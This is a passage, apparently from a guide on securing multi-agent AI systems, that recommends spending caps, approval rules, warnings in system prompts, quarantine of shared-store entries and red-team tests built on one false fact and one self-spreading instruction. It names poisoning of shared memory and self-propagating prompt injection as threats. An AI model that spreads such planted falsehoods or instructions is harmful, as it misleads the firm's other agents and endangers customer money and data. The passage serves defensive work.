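Building it will take time, so the firm should immediately put outgoing limits and approval rules on agents that handle money or customer data. It can also add the copying warning to every system prompt now. Once the records exist, it can enforce labels for those high-risk agents and quarantine new entries in shared stores, where one false statement can reach many readers. Finely tuned breakers will come later because each agent's limits depend on its normal traffic, but simple spending caps can start on the first day.

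A large firm can also afford a permanent group of testers who attack the assembled system. A small team can run a shorter test that covers only the system's irreversible actions and repeat it whenever the model changes. This test uses one false fact and one self-spreading instruction.
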